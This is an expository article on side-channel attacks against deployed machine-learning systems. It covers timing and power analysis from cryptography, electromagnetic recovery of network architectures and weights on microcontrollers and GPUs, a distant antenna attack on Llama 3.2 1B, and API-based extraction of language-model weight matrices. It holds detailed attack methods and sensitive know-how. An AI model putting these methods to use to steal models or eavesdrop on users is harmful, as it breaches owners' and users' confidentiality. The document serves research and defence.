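# Side-channel leakage from deployed machine-learning systems and the limits of the black-box assumption

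## What the black-box assumption says and what it leaves out

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, other than its intended output, that depends on secret data. Side channels can include the time a program takes, the current a chip draws, the electromagnetic field around the chip's wires and the size of the packets a program sends over a network. Cryptographers have studied them since the 1990s because they can reveal the secret key inside a smart card or a server. More recently, researchers have found similar leaks in machine-learning systems, from small image classifiers on microcontrollers to commercial chatbots.

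Much security work on machine learning leaves out side-channel leakage because it rests on the black-box assumption, which holds that an attacker learns nothing about a system except the outputs it returns to chosen inputs. This is a reasonable first approximation for a customer who queries a paid cloud service, but a poor one for someone who owns the device the model runs on, rents space on the same server or watches the network link.

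### What a trained model computes

A trained model is a mathematical function with many constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and the same weights serve every user. Engineers call each run of the trained function inference.

Most current models are neural networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer consists of many neurons, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its inputs. Inference therefore consists largely of multiplying weights, which the owner may want to keep secret, by values derived from the user's input, which the user may want to keep secret. A measurement that depends on the products can reveal information about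 both the weights and the input.

The last layer produces the logits, the raw scores for each possible output. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If an image classifier with three classes computes logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program reports the first class.

A language model works the same way, with tokens (words or word fragments) as its classes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) writes it as $f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$, where $p$ is the text so far, $g$ is all the layers but the last and outputs $h$ numbers, and $W$ is a matrix that converts those numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the LLaMA family, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000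 tokens. The system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

### What counts as secret

The owner of a model usually keeps its architecture and weights secret. The architecture is the number, type and size of the model's layers. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they account for most of the investment. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies hardware attacks at Binghamton University, puts the cost of GPT-4 above 100 million dollars in a post for SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Rakin also gives a second motive for theft, which is that anyone who has the architecture and weights can mount much stronger attacks on the model's behaviour and on the privacy of its training data.

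Users have their own secrets in what they send (a photograph, a medical question) and what they get back. People whose records are in the training data may want to hide even that fact, since being in a clinic's data set reveals that they were patients there.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) divides privacy attacks on predictive models into attacks on the training data, such as membership inference, and attacks on the model. Neither group covers attacks on a user's live query. This makes sense if the attacker typed the query and already knows what it contains, but for an eavesdropper, the query may be the most valuable target.

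### Black, grey and white boxes

Machine learning and cryptography use the same three colours for levels of access, with different meanings.

| Term | In machine learning | In cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The attacker sends queries and sees what the interface returns | The attacker sees inputs and outputs only |
| Grey-box | The attacker also has partial knowledge of the system, such as the architecture without the weights | The attacker also measures time, power or other physical effects |
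| White-box | The attacker knows the architecture and weights, and often the training data | The attacker controls the device and can read and alter its memory while the algorithm runs |

The definitions in the middle column mostly follow NIST. Those in the right column follow *White-Box Cryptography* (Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019), which traces the grey-box model to the discovery of side channels in the late 1990s and the white-box model to two 2002 papers on software that runs on an adversary's device.

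The machine-learning scale ranks attackers by what they know about the model and doesn't account for what they can measure. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 "black-box" attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by query access, the detail of the interface's replies, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Its most concrete example of unlimited black-box access is an attacker whose own hardware runs the model inside an enclave, a protected region of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. Such an attacker could also time every run and hold a probe over the chip.

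Even the "output" in the definition is loose, because an interface may return only the winning label, the scores of the top few classes, or every score. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct private data from a model, counts logits as part of black-box access, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places sampling probabilities under grey-box access. NIST classifies both attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels as black-box. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) says that some research claiming a black-box setting uses a grey-box one.

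The choice greatly affects what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker who knows the weights can create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, by computing the gradient, the direction in which to change the input. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes how an attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by moving the input $x$ a small step $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and measuring how much the attacker's objective $J$ changes.

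$$g(x) = \frac{J(f(x + \mu u)) - J(f(x))}{\mu}\,u$$

If a small change to the input lowers the score for "cat" from 2.00 to 1.98, the attacker learns that the change was in a useful direction. An interface that returns only the label will answer "cat" both times, so the gradient estimate is zero. Some attacks need only labels, but they have to search along the boundary where the label changes. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) argues that access to logits is a strong assumption, since a developer can withhold them. The paper's own attack on a microcontroller extracts the logits from electromagnetic emissions.

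Detailed outputs can disclose parts of the model itself, without any physical measurement. Carlini and colleagues used the fact that the matrix $W$ turns only $h$ numbers into a much longer list of logits. However many prompts an attacker sends, the resulting lists lie in an $h$-dimensional space, so at most $h$ of them are linearly independent. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with $h = 2{,}048$, the number of independent lists stopped growing at $h$, as expected. Commercial interfaces returned only a few top probabilities, but they let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, which allowed the team to rebuild the full lists. For under 20 dollars, they extracted the entire matrix $W$ of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

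### Why the assumption became common

The most obvious reason for the black-box assumption is that most people use commercial models through an interface. Cloud providers sell predictions by the query and keep the weights on their own machines. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interface that any customer has. Outside auditors long had much the same access. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, voluntary external audits of leading systems had mainly analysed inputs and outputs.

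A theorem or an experiment also needs a definite list of what the attacker sees. Carlini and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. They treat the interface as a "perfect oracle" that leaks nothing beyond what the prompt and reply imply, and they exclude timing side channels by name. Under that rule the cost of an attack comes down to a count of queries or tokens, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment without an oscilloscope. (The comparisons are less clean than they look. Suya and colleagues found papers that claimed to beat earlier attacks while giving their own attacker more information, and some of those claims fell once both sides had the same.)

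Defences focus on the same boundary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that the black-box nature of most cloud offerings gives "some inherent protection" against theft, and they list query monitoring, altered outputs and limited access as further measures. *Random Logit Scaling*, a recent defence of this type, scales the logits at random before the user sees any scores, which disrupts the gradient estimate. A positive factor leaves the largest logit largest, so the predicted label stays the same. I expect measures like this to work only against observers at the interface, because the chip still computes the original logits before scaling them.

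Division of labour also contributes to leaks. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) observed that security faults often come from interactions between components designed by different people, when cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers do not review each other's work. Similarly, the people who test a machine-learning model's behaviour seldom design the chip or the server software, and a leak can arise from the combination even if each part passes its own tests.

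### The gap between the analysis and the machine

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's architecture and weights, $x$ for an input and $y = f_\theta(x)$ for the output. Black-box analysis gives the observer $y$, usually for inputs of the observer's choosing. A real observer sees $y$ together with a signal

$$L = \ell(\theta, x, s, n)$$

where $s$ is the state of the hardware (the contents of its caches, its clock speed, the other programs running on it) and $n$ is noise. The function $\ell$ depends on the device and on where the observer stands. A network eavesdropper gets packet sizes and arrival times, while the owner of a device can record its supply current.

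For an attacker who wants the model, the black-box assumption amounts to the claim that $L$ adds nothing once $x$ and $y$ are known:

$$\Pr[\theta \mid x, y, L] = \Pr[\theta \mid x, y]$$

An eavesdropper on someone else's session may see neither $x$ nor $y$. The corresponding claim is then $\Pr[x, y \mid L] = \Pr[x, y]$, which is false if the signal $L$ depends on the conversation at all.

Neither equation follows from the mathematics of $f_\theta$. Two programs can compute the same function even if only one has a running time that depends on the secret, so a proof about $f_\theta$ can be correct and still fail to describe the product. The equations may also be stricter than practice requires, because a signal can depend on a secret too weakly for anyone to collect enough measurements to use it.

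Covert channels and fault attacks are related but fall outside this definition. In a covert channel, a sender deliberately encodes information in something like timing so that a cooperating receiver can read it. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the computation, for example with a laser pulse, and exploits the resulting errors.

### A four-digit code

Suppose a keypad checks a four-digit code and shows only whether it is correct. There are $10^4 = 10{,}000$ possible codes, and an observer who sees only that result may need to try them all.

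Now suppose the checker compares digits from left to right, stops at the first wrong one and takes one microsecond per comparison. (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun note that comparison routines typically branch at a mismatch.) Suppose also that the code is 7352. The attacker tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on. The checker rejects every guess with a wrong first digit after one microsecond, but it takes two to reject 7000 because it also compares the second digit. The attacker keeps the 7 and tries 7100, 7200 and 7300, and 7300 takes three microseconds. The attacker needs at most ten guesses for each position, so at most 40 for the whole code.

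Guessing an $n$-digit code takes up to $10^n$ attempts from the answers alone, but at most $10n$ with timing, because timing lets the attacker test each digit separately. A reasonable-looking query limit can therefore fail completely. If a keypad with a four-digit code locks after 100 attempts, an attacker who sees only the answers has a 1% chance of finding the code, while one who also measures timing needs at most 40 attempts. A checker that always compares all four digits computes the same function and removes this particular timing difference.

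Noise increases the number of measurements a timing attack needs. If the measured times fluctuate with a standard deviation of ten microseconds, a single reading cannot show a one-microsecond step. Averaging 1,000 readings of each guess cuts the uncertainty to about 0.3 microseconds, but 40 guesses then take 40,000 attempts, and trying every code would be quicker. For an eight-digit code, the same procedure takes 80,000 attempts, while trying every code takes up to 100 million. Whether a leak matters depends on the size of the signal, the noise, the number of measurements the observer can make and the effort required by the attack it replaces.

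### How cryptography met the same problem

Cryptographers had also relied on the black-box assumption. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) challenged the intuition that running time could reveal only a little about a key, such as how many of its bits are 1. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used public-key systems, raise a message $m$ to a secret exponent $k$ modulo $n$. A simple program works through the bits of $k$, squaring a running result at every step and doing an extra multiplication only where the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

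An attacker who knows the first few bits can reproduce the calculation up to that point. For each message, the attacker predicts how long the next step would take under each guess for the next bit and subtracts the prediction from the measured total. A correct guess removes real variation from the times, while a wrong guess adds unrelated variation, so the attacker keeps the guess that leaves the smaller spread. The attacker then repeats the process for the next bit, using the same measurements. The attacker can detect a mistake because no later guess fits after a wrong bit.

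Kocher tried this on a 120-MHz Pentium running a standard cryptographic toolkit, where one modular multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. With 250 timings per test, the attack identified the correct guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker because the timings were accurate and the method assumes the attacker knows the target's design, although Kocher thought an attacker could probably infer the design from timing too.

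Power analysis followed in 1999. Kocher and colleagues put a small resistor in a device's supply line and recorded the current during encryption. On a smart card running DES, then a standard cipher, the algorithm's 16 rounds were visible in a single recording, or trace. Their statistical method, differential power analysis, could detect much fainter effects. The attacker records many encryptions, guesses six bits of the key, uses the guess to predict one internal bit in each encryption, and sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted bit. If the guess is right, the difference between the group averages has spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit. A wrong guess makes the grouping effectively random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate.

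As with the keypad, the attack needs far fewer guesses because it tests the secret in pieces. Testing the 48-bit round key in eight blocks of six bits takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, while the whole key has about 281 trillion possible values. In one experiment, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that point in the trace, but averaging 10,000 traces made the effect clear. The team reported extracting keys from almost 50 products, and standards for testing cryptographic devices now address this kind of leakage.

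None of this refuted a theorem. As *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2012) puts it, the fault lay with the model of the algorithm "as a fully opaque black box". Micali and Reyzin (2004), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, set out to replace that model. Their leakage function takes three arguments: the machine's internal configuration, the setting of the measuring apparatus and a random string that represents noise. Five informal axioms govern it:

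1. Computation, and only computation, leaks information. Data at rest in memory does not leak.
2. The same computation leaks different information on different computers.
3. What leaks depends on the measurement the observer chooses.
4. Leakage is local: what a component leaks depends on its own computation, whatever larger system contains it.
5. An efficient algorithm could compute everything that leaks from the machine's internal configuration.

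The second and third axioms imply that an algorithm in the abstract has no single leakage figure. Without the fifth, the theory would fail, because an attacker might learn from a measurement the solution to a problem that no feasible computation could solve.

The first axiom proved the most contentious. *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) contrasts it with a later model in which everything can leak, including stored data. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* gave encryption and signature schemes that remain secure without the axiom, even if an attacker learns a constant fraction of the secret memory in every period between key updates. In 2019, *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin) described 15 years of considerable progress, including provable defences against some side-channel attacks.

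These results apply only partly to machine learning. The schemes for continual leakage replace the secret key at intervals, so old measurements lose their value, and Kocher's timing attack fails if the system picks a new exponent for each operation. A deployed model's weights are harder to replace and stay the same from one query to the next. Unless the implementation randomises how it represents them, an observer can keep accumulating measurements for as long as the model is in service.

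## Recovering a model's architecture and weights from power and electromagnetic signals

An attacker who holds a device can record the current its chip draws, or the electromagnetic field around the chip, and compare the recording with what the model's arithmetic should produce. Researchers have recovered whole small networks this way on microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in wearables and household devices. On graphics processors (GPUs), they have recovered weights from the first layer or two of image classifiers. The evidence for a language model is much thinner, since researchers have identified one weight and narrowed down two, assuming the neighbouring weights were known.

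### Why current and field depend on the data

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS circuits, in which transistors connect each internal wire either to the supply voltage, which stands for a 1, or to ground, which stands for a 0. The wire and the transistors it feeds hold a small amount of charge. When the wire goes from 0 to 1, charge flows in from the supply, and when it goes back to 0, the charge drains to ground. A wire that keeps its value draws very little. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the power spent on switching as

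$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha\, C_L V_{DD}^2 f$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of time the transistors spend switching, $C_L$ the load capacitance, $V_{DD}$ the supply voltage and $f$ the switching frequency. The voltage and the capacitance barely change from one run to the next, but $\alpha$ depends on how many bits flip, and that depends on the data. Chips also draw some current when nothing switches, and this static share has grown as transistors have shrunk. The attacks described below all target the switching.

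Moving charge produces a magnetic field, so the same activity is measurable outside the chip. A small probe mostly picks up the field from the nearest part of the chip, while the voltage across a resistor in the supply line depends on the total current drawn by everything the line feeds.

An attacker can't simulate every wire, so the usual approach is to predict the signal by counting bits. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its binary digits are 1. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many digits differ, which equals the Hamming weight of their exclusive-or ($\oplus$):

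$$HW(a) = \sum_i a_i, \qquad HD(a,b) = \sum_i (a_i \oplus b_i)$$

For example, 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4, and its Hamming distance from 11011001 is 5. If the chip overwrites the first number with the second in a register (a small store inside the processor), five bits flip.

The choice between Hamming weight and Hamming distance depends on the hardware. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used the Hamming weight because the target microcontrollers reset the data bus, the wires that carry values to and from memory, to all zeros before each instruction. The number of wires that rise is then the number of ones in the new value. The Hamming distance suits a register that still holds its old value when the new one is written. Both counts are crude because they treat every bit alike and ignore the difference in power draw between a rise and a fall. They still work because an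 attack only needs a prediction that roughly correlates with the signal.

### Reading layers from the shape of one trace

An attacker can often read a network's architecture from a trace by eye, without statistical analysis. A simple program on a microcontroller computes one neuron at a time, first doing a series of multiplications and then applying the non-linear activation function. These two steps look different in the electromagnetic signal. In a trace that Batina and colleagues recorded from a network with one hidden layer of six neurons, the pattern visibly repeats six times. A close-up from a larger network shows the 20 separate multiplications of a single neuron.

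The duration of the activation step reveals which activation function the network uses. In 2,000 measurements of each function on an 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, averaged about 6 microseconds, and softmax averaged 814. Two S-shaped functions, sigmoid and tanh, averaged 189 and 185 microseconds, too close to distinguish from a single reading. But tanh sometimes finished in 52 microseconds, while sigmoid always took at least 152, so repeated readings with different inputs distinguish them.

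Boundaries between layers were harder to see because each layer repeats the same pattern. To find them, the team attacked a neuron's weights twice, once assuming it belonged to the current layer and once assuming it belonged to the next. The wrong assumption leads to the wrong inputs, so the resulting predictions fit the measurements less well.

A GPU runs many threads at once, so the signals from individual neurons overlap, but the layers can still be told apart. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. In their trace from the Jetson Nano, two layers appear as separate blocks because Nvidia's software launches each layer as its own GPU program. Within a layer, the signal drops almost to zero where the threads wait for one another, and these drops separate the set-up, the multiplications and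 the activation step.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2022 that a $3 induction sensor on a GPU's power cable can reveal a neural network's layers and how they connect.

In many such attacks, the attacker chooses from a list of architectures studied in advance. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), for example, combines electromagnetic and timing measurements to distinguish between image classifiers. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach fails on any design outside the list. They attacked the Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks on small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design.

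The TPUXtract attacker records a trace of the victim model, then uses the same set-up to record a test model for every possible first layer. The attacker keeps the layer whose trace correlates best with the start of the victim's trace, tests every possible second layer after it, and continues to the end of the network. The attack follows this order because a layer's signal also depends on the size of the data that earlier layers pass to it. With 5,528 configurations per layer, a library made in advance would need about 31 million recordings to cover just two layers, while making the recordings during the attack takes 5,528 per layer.

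The attack by Kurian and colleagues recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. It needed one trace per candidate and about three hours per layer. They tested it on 18 published models with 28 to 242 layers, so the deepest would take about 30 days. The average accuracy was 99.91%, and the errors were small, such as 963 nodes for a layer that had 965. This assumes that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed the layers that add or concatenate two inputs. The team could identify these earlier layers for additions, but not for concatenations, by setting the weights of suspected layers to zero. An attacker may not have enough control over the victim's model to do that.

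### Correlation analysis of one weight

Weights need statistics because the effect of any one of them on the signal is tiny. The standard method is correlation analysis, which finds the guess whose predicted signal correlates best with the measured one. It is a close relative of the differential power analysis that broke smart cards, but it uses every bit of an intermediate value where the original method sorted traces by one bit. To recover a weight, an attacker who knows the inputs proceeds as follows:

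1. Run the model on $N$ different inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and record one trace for each. Call the measurement at moment $t$ in trace $i$ $m_i(t)$.
2. Choose a candidate weight $w$ and predict the bit count of each product, $h_i(w) = HW(w \cdot x_i)$.
3. At every moment $t$, compute the correlation between the predictions and the measurements across all $N$ traces.
4. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the highest peak.

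The correlation is Pearson's coefficient:

$$\rho(w,t) = \frac{\sum_i \left(h_i(w) - \bar h(w)\right)\left(m_i(t) - \bar m(t)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(h_i(w) - \bar h(w)\right)^2 \; \sum_i \left(m_i(t) - \bar m(t)\right)^2}}$$

Here $\bar h(w)$ and $\bar m(t)$ are averages over the $N$ traces. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and adding a constant to the measurements or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how many millivolts each bit adds to the measurement or how much current the rest of the chip draws.

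Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7. Suppose also that there is no noise, so the measurement equals the Hamming weight of the product. The products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, or 11, 110, 1111 and 10101 in binary, so the attacker measures 2, 2, 4 and 3.

| Guess | Predicted products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
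| 4 | 4, 8, 20, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |

The attack rules out 4 and 5 but can't distinguish 3 from 6. Doubling a number in binary appends a zero, which leaves the count of ones unchanged. As long as the products fit in the register, the guesses 3, 6, 12 and 24 therefore all predict the same series of counts for any inputs, and extra traces can't separate them.

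Attacks on neural networks avoid this problem by targeting accumulated sums as well as products. A neuron adds its products one after another, and the chip stores each running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Suppose the running total was 1 before the chip added the product in the example. The new totals for the true weight are 4, 7, 16 and 22, with Hamming weights 1, 3, 1 and 3. For the guess 6, they are 7, 13, 31 and 43, with Hamming weights 3, 3, 5 and 4. The correlation between the two series of Hamming weights is −0.30, so the attacker can reject 6. A weight and its double give products with the same Hamming weights, but adding the running total makes the Hamming weights differ.

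This requires knowing $s_{j-1}$, so the attacker recovers a neuron's weights in order, using each result to predict the next total. Recovering nine 8-bit weights from the running totals takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, compared with $2^{72}$ from the final total alone. The first weight is harder to recover because nothing precedes it. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found its correlation unreliable and recommends guessing the first two weights together.

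Noise determines how many traces an attack needs. With $N$ traces, the correlation of a wrong guess fluctuates around its expected value by roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 traces, so the margin between the right guess and the best wrong one must be well above that. In one experiment by Batina and colleagues, the correct weight reached a correlation of about 0.34 at one step of the calculation and stood out after 10,000 traces. At another step it reached only about 0.1, and they needed around 50,000 traces. Researchers often report progress as a key rank, the number of wrong candidates that score above the right one, so a rank of 0 means the attack has succeeded.

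### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Experiments on small networks, including image networks, cover a wide range of hardware, and they recover a much smaller share of the model on more parallel chips.

| Work | Device | Traces | Time | Weights and biases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI NN* | 8-bit AVR and 32-bit ARM microcontrollers | About 1,000 per weight on the AVR and twice that on the ARM; up to 50,000 for a convolutional network | About one second per averaged trace for one mid-sized network | Whole networks, approximately |
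| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Up to 20 million | 11 to 12 days of recording and alignment, then 6 minutes per weight | 9,564, from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Up to 3 million | 2 days, then 5 minutes per weight | 316, from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Not given | 288, the whole first layer of a two-layer network |

*CSI NN* is the founding work. Batina and colleagues opened the chip's package, held a probe over the chip and measured its electromagnetic signals while feeding the network random inputs. Their largest fully connected network had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, about 279,000 weights in total, and classified handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. Its accuracy on the test images was 98.16%. The copy recovered from the measurements reached 98.15%, with an average weight error of 0.0025. They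 also copied a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called kernels across an image. The original scored 78.47% on a set of colour photographs, and the copy scored 78.11%.

The copies work even though their weights are slightly wrong. A network with a weight of 0.890625 in place of 0.89, one of the reported results, behaves almost identically, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. Batina and colleagues used this tolerance to shorten the search by testing values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. Accounts differ on how complete the recovery was. In a table of earlier work, Kurian and colleagues note that *CSI NN* didn't extract biases, the constants that neurons add to their totals, and they list its weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful. *CSI NN* reports success on that chip, including the accuracy figures above.

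GPUs are harder to attack because many threads switch at once, so the signal from any single product is mixed with hundreds of others. The scheduler also starts threads at slightly different times in each run, and the clock drifts. Nvidia's inference software is also closed, so an outsider doesn't know the order in which it adds the products.

The BarraCUDA team first disassembled that software to find the running totals. They then used their own board, loaded with weights they had chosen, to learn where to hold the probe and when each weight affects the signal. This preparation, called profiling, is common. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horvath, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks, lists among the capabilities attackers generally have an identical device for profiling and a target without countermeasures such as masking or shuffling. Every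 weight-recovery attack in the survey's table either extracts the architecture first or assumes it, and the only one that targets a GPU is an early version of BarraCUDA.

For the measurements, the team removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with an external fan and placed the probe between capacitors in the power supply. The target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters in its standard form. By that measure, the 9,564 parameters from the Jetson Nano are about 0.2% of the model, and the 316 from the Orin Nano are less than 0.01%. (The larger figure comes from the paper's summary table. Its text also describes the experiment as extracting one kernel from each of the two layers, which would be fewer.)

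The two boards use different number formats, which affects how far the attack can go. The Jetson Nano uses 16-bit numbers and brings one new weight at a time into each running total, which leaves about 35,000 candidates in the plausible range. On the Orin Nano, one instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to the total. In the first layer of the test network, only one product was non-zero, so the attacker had 256 candidates. In deeper layers, all four weights are unknown at once, which gives $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

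An attacker who controls the inputs can avoid this by setting three of the four to zero. Horvath and colleagues did so for a separate network with a single fully connected layer. Deeper in a network, the attacker would have to find inputs to the whole model that produce zeros in the right places, and the team leaves open whether this works in practice. They think extracting a full model would take more computing power than they have, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

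*Kraken*, from March 2026, moved the attack to tensor cores, the circuits in newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices in one step. Language models rely heavily on them. The extra parallelism would normally mean extra noise, but the team turned part of it into signal. BarraCUDA had predicted the bit flips of one thread. In a tensor-core instruction, the chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time, so Horvath and colleagues predicted all 16 and added them up:

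$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} HD\left(s_d^{\,i},\, s_{d+1}^{\,i}\right)$$

where $s_d^{\,i}$ and $s_{d+1}^{\,i}$ are the old and new totals for input $i$. A simple calculation shows why this helps. If the 16 counts vary independently and by the same amount, any one of them correlates with their sum at only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$. Predicting the whole sum raises that to 1 before other noise enters. The number of traces an attack needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so in this ideal case the attacker needs 16 times fewer.

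A kernel slides across the image, so the chip uses each weight many times in the same trace. The team also added the measurements from two or three of these moments, squared the result and correlated it with the combined prediction. For one weight, combining three moments brought the key rank to 0 after about 10,000 traces. The paper gives two averages for the simpler method, 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, so the size of the general improvement is uncertain. The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, but they chose the inputs so that each total depended on a single weight.

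### What Kraken shows for a language model

The second half of *Kraken* concerns Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The team placed an antenna 25 or 100 cm from the chip, in the latter case with a pane of glass in between, and tuned a software-defined radio to the card's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. They treated the clock as a carrier wave whose strength varies with the data:

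$$s(t) = A(t)\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

The radio removes the carrier and keeps $A(t)$, so the attacker doesn't need an oscilloscope fast enough to follow the clock. The attacker also doesn't have to open the chip package or remove a heat sink.

Coarse features are clearly visible in the recordings, where each generated token appears as a separate burst of activity and larger batches take longer. A statistical test on 300,000 traces detected a difference between runs where one weight was fixed and runs where it was random. The test shows that the weight's value affects the signal at a distance, but not that anyone can recover that value.

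The team's attempt to read weight values relied on assumptions that greatly favored the attacker. The tensor-core instruction adds eight products at a time. The team assumed that the attacker already knew the inputs and seven of the eight weights, and they restricted the eighth weight to 5,106 possible values. They then recorded 4,000 inputs 500 times each, for a total of 2 million traces, at 100 cm through the glass. They did this for one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the last.

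Without the head start, the seven other products contribute an unknown sum of up to 32 bits, which raises the search to about 44 bits per weight, or 18 trillion candidates. Even this search works only if the attacker can hold the other products constant while varying one input. An attacker who can only choose text can't do that, because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. Horvath and colleagues suggest that forcing the values might take something like a laser, and they describe the attack at a distance as not yet practical.

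They propose a smaller target, the weights that many developers add when they adapt an open model with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set, so a thief who has the open model needs only the additions. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical LoRA addition of rank 8 has 32,768 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself. The target is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the three weights belonged to the ordinary matrices of the published model.

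Whether the antenna was in the far field depends on what was radiating. Engineers place the boundary between the near and far field at $2D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the size of the radiating object and $\lambda$ the wavelength. The team treats the 2.5 cm chip as the source, which puts the boundary at about 1 cm, but acknowledges that something else may be radiating. If the source were a 30 cm stretch of the card, the boundary would be at 1.5 metres, and the antenna would have been in the near field throughout. In either case, the team found that a signal related to the weights reaches an antenna a metre away.

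### How weight recovery scales

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, while a network can have billions of weights, and how each weight leaks depends on its layer and the data. An attack that recovers one weight quickly may therefore be infeasible for a whole model.

*Everything Everywhere AI* (Batina, 2026), slides from a March 2026 talk, reports that recording and aligning traces from the Jetson Nano takes 11 to 12 days, and that recovering each weight then takes six minutes. At that rate, recovering a billion weights would take about 11,400 years. The recording time matters less, because the attacker can use the same traces for every weight in them.

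Newer boards reduce this time only slightly. The Orin Nano cut recording and alignment to two days, but the analysis still took five minutes per weight, or about 9,500 years for a billion weights. *Kraken* reduced the number of traces from 300,000 to 10,000 for one favourable weight. If analysis time is proportional to the number of traces, the same reduction for every weight would cut the analysis to ten seconds per weight and the total to about 320 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every weight is as favourable as that one.

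Parallel processing makes a much bigger difference. BarraCUDA describes the process as highly parallelisable, and 10,000 processors working at six minutes per weight would recover a billion weights in just over a year. If that were the only constraint, a state or a large company could afford the attack. But each running total depends on the weights before it, so a neuron with 2,048 inputs takes 2,048 sequential steps, or about eight and a half days, however many processors the attacker has. The attacker must also recover the layers in order, because computing each layer's inputs requires the weights of the layers before it.

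That last dependence also spreads mistakes from layer to layer. A wrong weight in the first layer gives wrong inputs for the second, so predictions for the second layer correlate poorly with the measurements even when the guessed weight is right. Horvath, Lauret and colleagues conclude from simulations that current methods of weight extraction are inefficient for this reason. Batina and colleagues had described the effort as growing linearly with the size of the network, and they recovered a five-layer network with a small average error, so errors need not ruin the result at that depth. Neither finding shows what would happen over dozens of layers on a noisy GPU.

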